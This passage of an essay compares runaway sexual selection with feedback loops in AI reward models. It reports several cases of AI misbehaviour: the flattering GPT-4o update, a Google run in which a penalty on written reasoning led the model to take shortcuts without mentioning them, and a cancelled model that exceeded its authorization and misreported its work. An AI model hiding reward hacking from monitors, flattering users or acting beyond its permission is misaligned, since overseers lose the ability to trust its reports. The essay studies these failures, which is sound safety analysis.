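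The collapse appears in toy simulations. In one, ordinary retraining first moved the policy towards the best output and then let it drift away. Enlarging the reward model's two layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the drift. With the small reward model, training on all past data instead of the latest 50 examples brought the policy close to the optimum. The drift therefore probably came from a reward model that was too small and retained too little from earlier data, rather than from a preference that kept growing.

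An informal explanation in the paper also differs from Fisher's process, because no single preference keeps growing. By the time retraining has corrected the evaluator's scores for one kind of overrated output, the policy has switched to another.

### Evaluators that learn from what they selected

A closer match to Fisher's inherited link would be a loop in which the outputs that one evaluator selects train the next evaluator. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such a loop in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*. They train the policy against the current reward model and collect answers to the same prompts from the old and new policies. They then train the reward model to prefer the new answers, assuming that the newer policy is better. If the original reward model slightly overrates length, the new answers will tend to be longer, and training on them will make the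 next reward model favour length even more.

In Lande's equations, the preference moves by B/G for every unit the ornament moves. In Mutual-Taught, the reward model learns directly from the difference between old and new answers, which is the movement of the trait. This requires no covariance across a population, so it is closer to the exposure effect that ψ measures. Whether a runaway could follow depends on how far the reward model's preference moves for each unit of length, which Shi and colleagues did not measure.

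Their results contain no clear runaway. After two updates, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, had risen from 84.7% to 87.0%. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of similar training against a frozen reward model.

Changes in answer length are harder to interpret. Answers grew by 2% in the first policy update and by 12% in the second, which came after the reward model's update. With the frozen reward model, answers became 3% shorter between the first round and the third. An increase in the reward for length would produce this difference. But a single jump in length is weak evidence of such an increase, because under another training method that also left the reward model frozen, answers grew by 19% in the second round and then shortened again.

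Mutual-Taught also limits how far the reward model can drift. Each update starts from the original reward model, and the training data includes pairs that the original model labelled. When Shi and colleagues left those pairs out, the reward model became slightly less accurate. A filter removes pairs in which the current reward model scores the old answer much higher, but this does little to prevent a growing bias toward length, because a reward model that overrates length will tend to score the longer answer higher.

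Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, go further and use the reward model's own scores as labels. After initial training on outside preference data, the reward model scores several responses to each prompt and compares each score with an estimate of the average for that prompt. The update pushes high scores up and low scores down, leaving out responses near the average. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Training on its own scores could still have strengthened a bias in them, since a reward model can become more accurate overall while also overrating long responses more.

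In self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the policy and the evaluator are the same model. It writes responses, judges them and trains on its judgements. This training changes the parameters that produce the next judgements, so learning to write longer answers could also make the model score length more or less favourably. A genetic counterpart is pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. Gauthier and colleagues leave the case of shared parameters to future work.

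There is little evidence on self-rewarding. Shi and colleagues ran a later variant called Meta-Rewarding for three rounds, and its answers became slightly shorter each round. That counts against a runaway in length, at least over so few rounds. The RLHF Book lecture reports that the original method's high benchmark scores did not hold up in real use, and that some benchmarks later added corrections for length. This suggests a bias in the benchmarks' judges, but it is not evidence that the model's own preferences had shifted.

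AI judges may also favour familiar outputs from the start. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good ones from other models. Preference leakage is a similar bias towards the outputs of a related model, such as one trained on text from the judge. Either bias could start the process by giving the policy's existing style a higher score. A runaway would also require the bias to grow, as it might if developers trained the next judge on the selected outputs.

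### How often the evaluator changes

In Lande's model, ornament and preference each change once per generation. AI training has no fixed schedule.

| Experiment | Policy training per evaluator update | Source of new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 6,000 steps | A larger model in the role of human raters |
| Gauthier and colleagues, toy neural network | 15 steps | True values |
| Gauthier and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 1 step | A frozen copy of the original model |
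| Hong and colleagues | 1 step | A rule-based check |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 step | The reward model's own scores |
| Shi and colleagues | 2 training phases | The assumption that newer answers are better |

The two-to-one ratio in Mutual-Taught is between whole training phases of about 20,000 prompts each, so the number of individual policy steps per evaluator update is much higher.

The ratio need not determine whether a runaway occurs. In the invented example for Lande's model, suppose the evaluator stays frozen until the trait has gone as far as the current preference can push it, and the preference then rises by 0.3 for every unit the trait has moved. The trait stops at 5 in the first phase, 12.5 in the second and about 24 in the third, so it still runs away. If the preference rises by only 0.1 per unit, the trait stops at 5, 7.5 and 8.75, approaching 10, where it also settles when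 trait and preference both change in every generation. The threshold for a runaway is 0.2 per unit whether the preference changes in phases or in every generation.

Longer phases do make a runaway harder to recognize, because the preference changes only between phases.

Longer phases also let the policy move further into outputs that are missing from the evaluator's training data. Gao and colleagues estimated that, in reinforcement learning, covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with retraining between them, raises the final gold score by c × d × log k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The estimate assumes that a and c stay the same in every round and that raters provide fresh labels, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. If the labels come from the evaluator's own selections instead, frequent retraining could strengthen a bias sooner.

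## How developers change evaluators in practice

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose when to update the evaluator and which labels to use. A developer controls the evaluator and can retarget it, which means deliberately changing what it rewards. A hen can't do the same, because the preference that drives tails to grow is shared across the whole population.

### Why one peahen cannot correct the taste

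In the runaway row of the invented example for Lande's model, at t = 10 and p = 4, each extra unit of tail lowers a male's survival by about 10% and brings him about 20% more matings, so a male one unit above average leaves about 10% more offspring. If one hen instead picks a male whose tail genes put him one unit below average, her sons inherit half the difference and leave about 5% fewer offspring than average, because all the other hens still prefer long tails. Hens can't coordinate, but if they all dropped the preference at once, the same sons would leave about 5% more offspring than average.

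On the line of balance points, where mating success and survival cancel out, a hen neither gains nor loses by choosing a plainer male, so selection doesn't correct the preference unless choosiness itself reduces her fitness.

It is also unclear what a corrected taste would be for hens. Defining a male's real quality as his fitness minus whatever he gains from being preferred may not work, because hens may also prefer males that build nests or bring food, and those males do help to raise chicks. A developer, by contrast, usually has some idea of what the evaluator is for, and removing a reward for length changes the score of every answer at once.

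### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault largely to the reward signals. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

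The fault therefore came from retargeting, and nothing suggests a runaway. OpenAI's staff had deliberately changed the mix of rewards, and the new mix favoured something they didn't want.

Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight and released the model. By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI detected the problem three days after the release began and had fully corrected it after five.

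Restoring an old version is quicker than retargeting, since the developer only has to put a saved copy of the policy back into service, whereas a population of birds has no saved copy of its ancestors. OpenAI turned to the evaluator after restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

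OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, so five days is short by comparison. A bias that grew from one update to the next would have to go unnoticed several times in a row, which is less likely if users can see it in their own conversations.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

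*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

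As a rough estimate, if the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80. The model would then have been taking more shortcuts while writing less about them, so none of the drop in hacking-related language under the penalty would reflect better behaviour.

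This is ordinary Goodhart behaviour against a fixed penalty that used the model's words as a proxy for its actions. Google's researchers could recognize it because they also examined the solutions. If they had counted only the words, the penalty would have seemed to work. The researchers also rely on written reasoning to catch shortcuts, and it is less useful for this once training has discouraged the model from mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

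Faults of this kind can stay hidden for a long time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test that measures this ability did not exist yet.

### Checks outside the training score

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and refuse to release the resulting model. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short in staying within its authorization and in telling users what work it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Jain also said it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive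 Than Predecessor'*).

The improvement and the failures may be connected. According to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, a tendency to continue without permission can spread along with persistence, as in the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe. This is a conjecture, since Jain gave no cause in the statement.

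Failing a release test doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model gets no practice at passing the test, and developers can learn something from a pass that they can't learn from a high training score. The test still has to cover the right things. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI also reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though this is the company's assessment of its own fix.

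A release test can become an optimization target over several generations of models, even if no model trains on it. If a company builds each new model on earlier ones that passed, it is selecting for models that pass.

### A simulation of repeated testing

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this kind of selection in a simulated population. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers: an alignment signal (how much it helps on the test) and a true value (how much good it does in the world). Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation, and true value has no effect on copying. A belief with a positive signal and a negative value counts as deceptive, regardless of intent.

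The correlation between signal and value, ρ (rho), measures how good the test is. When both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is:

deceptive share = ¼ − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

At ρ = 0.8, about 10% of all beliefs are harmful but have a positive signal. Since only half of all beliefs have a positive signal, about one in five of the beliefs that raise a model's score is harmful, and the test cannot separate them from the rest. Some of them can spread to every model in the population. Eicher reports that even at this correlation, the deceptive beliefs that became fixed in this way varied from run to run, but does not quantify the variation. The final deceptive share was 35% when signal and value were unrelated and fell to zero when they matched perfectly.

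Selecting more strongly on the same test barely helped. In the simplest version, the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% at every selection strength Eicher tried. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner. In a later version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three clusters, one of which combined high test scores with negative value. When only a tenth of the initial beliefs came from that cluster, deceptive beliefs still made up 32% at the end.

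Eicher then tried improving the tests, with mixed results:

- Raising the correlation during the run cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. True value rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance.
- Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs left test scores about the same and lowered true value.
- Doing both, and also letting copied models swap some beliefs for new ones, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no measurable loss in test scores.

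The random swaps, or mutations, correspond roughly to fine-tuning a model between versions. Eicher compared each scenario only with an unimproved baseline and did not test the ingredients in pairs, so we can't tell from the simulation whether the mutations were essential. They were not enough without better tests, since in earlier runs with mutation and a fixed test, stronger selection raised scores but slightly lowered true value.

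The selected models never change the evaluator's preferences in this simulation, so it is about Goodhart's law over many generations, not Fisherian runaway. Eicher also raises the correlation directly, whereas a company would first have to do the hardest part, which is finding out which high-scoring behaviours are harmful.

### Where the standard comes from

Retargeting works only if developers keep a standard that training has not already shaped. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows how this can fail. The new reward signal used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small user trial that persuaded the company to go ahead drew on the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial therefore measured whether the model pleased users, which it had been trained to do. The testers who felt uneasy were applying a different standard, but OpenAI overruled them.

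Competition could put a developer in a position more like the peahen's. If users prefer flattering models, a company that removes the flattery on its own may lose them to its rivals, just as a peahen with plain sons has fewer grandchildren. The GPT-4o trial is some evidence that user approval can favour the same trait as a faulty reward. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI published no figures from the trial and later withdrew the model even though trial users had liked it. User feedback after the release had helped to expose the fault. The company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite the commercial cost of having nothing new to sell in October. Rival developers can also talk to each other, which hens can't do. Stanciuc reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were among those calling for the whole industry to slow down, although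 such a call is far from an agreement about what to reward.

A deeper problem would arise if using AI changed people's own judgement, a human version of Bailey and Moore's exposure effect. A developer who asked users what they wanted would then be retargeting towards whatever the last model had taught them to like. None of the companies in these cases measured this. OpenAI's trial recorded whether users liked the new model, but not whether using it changed their tastes. To find out, researchers could ask people to rate a fixed set of answers, assign half of them to a flattering model and half to a plainer one for a few weeks, and then have everyone rate the same answers again. If only the first group came to rate flattering answers higher, exposure would be the likely cause.
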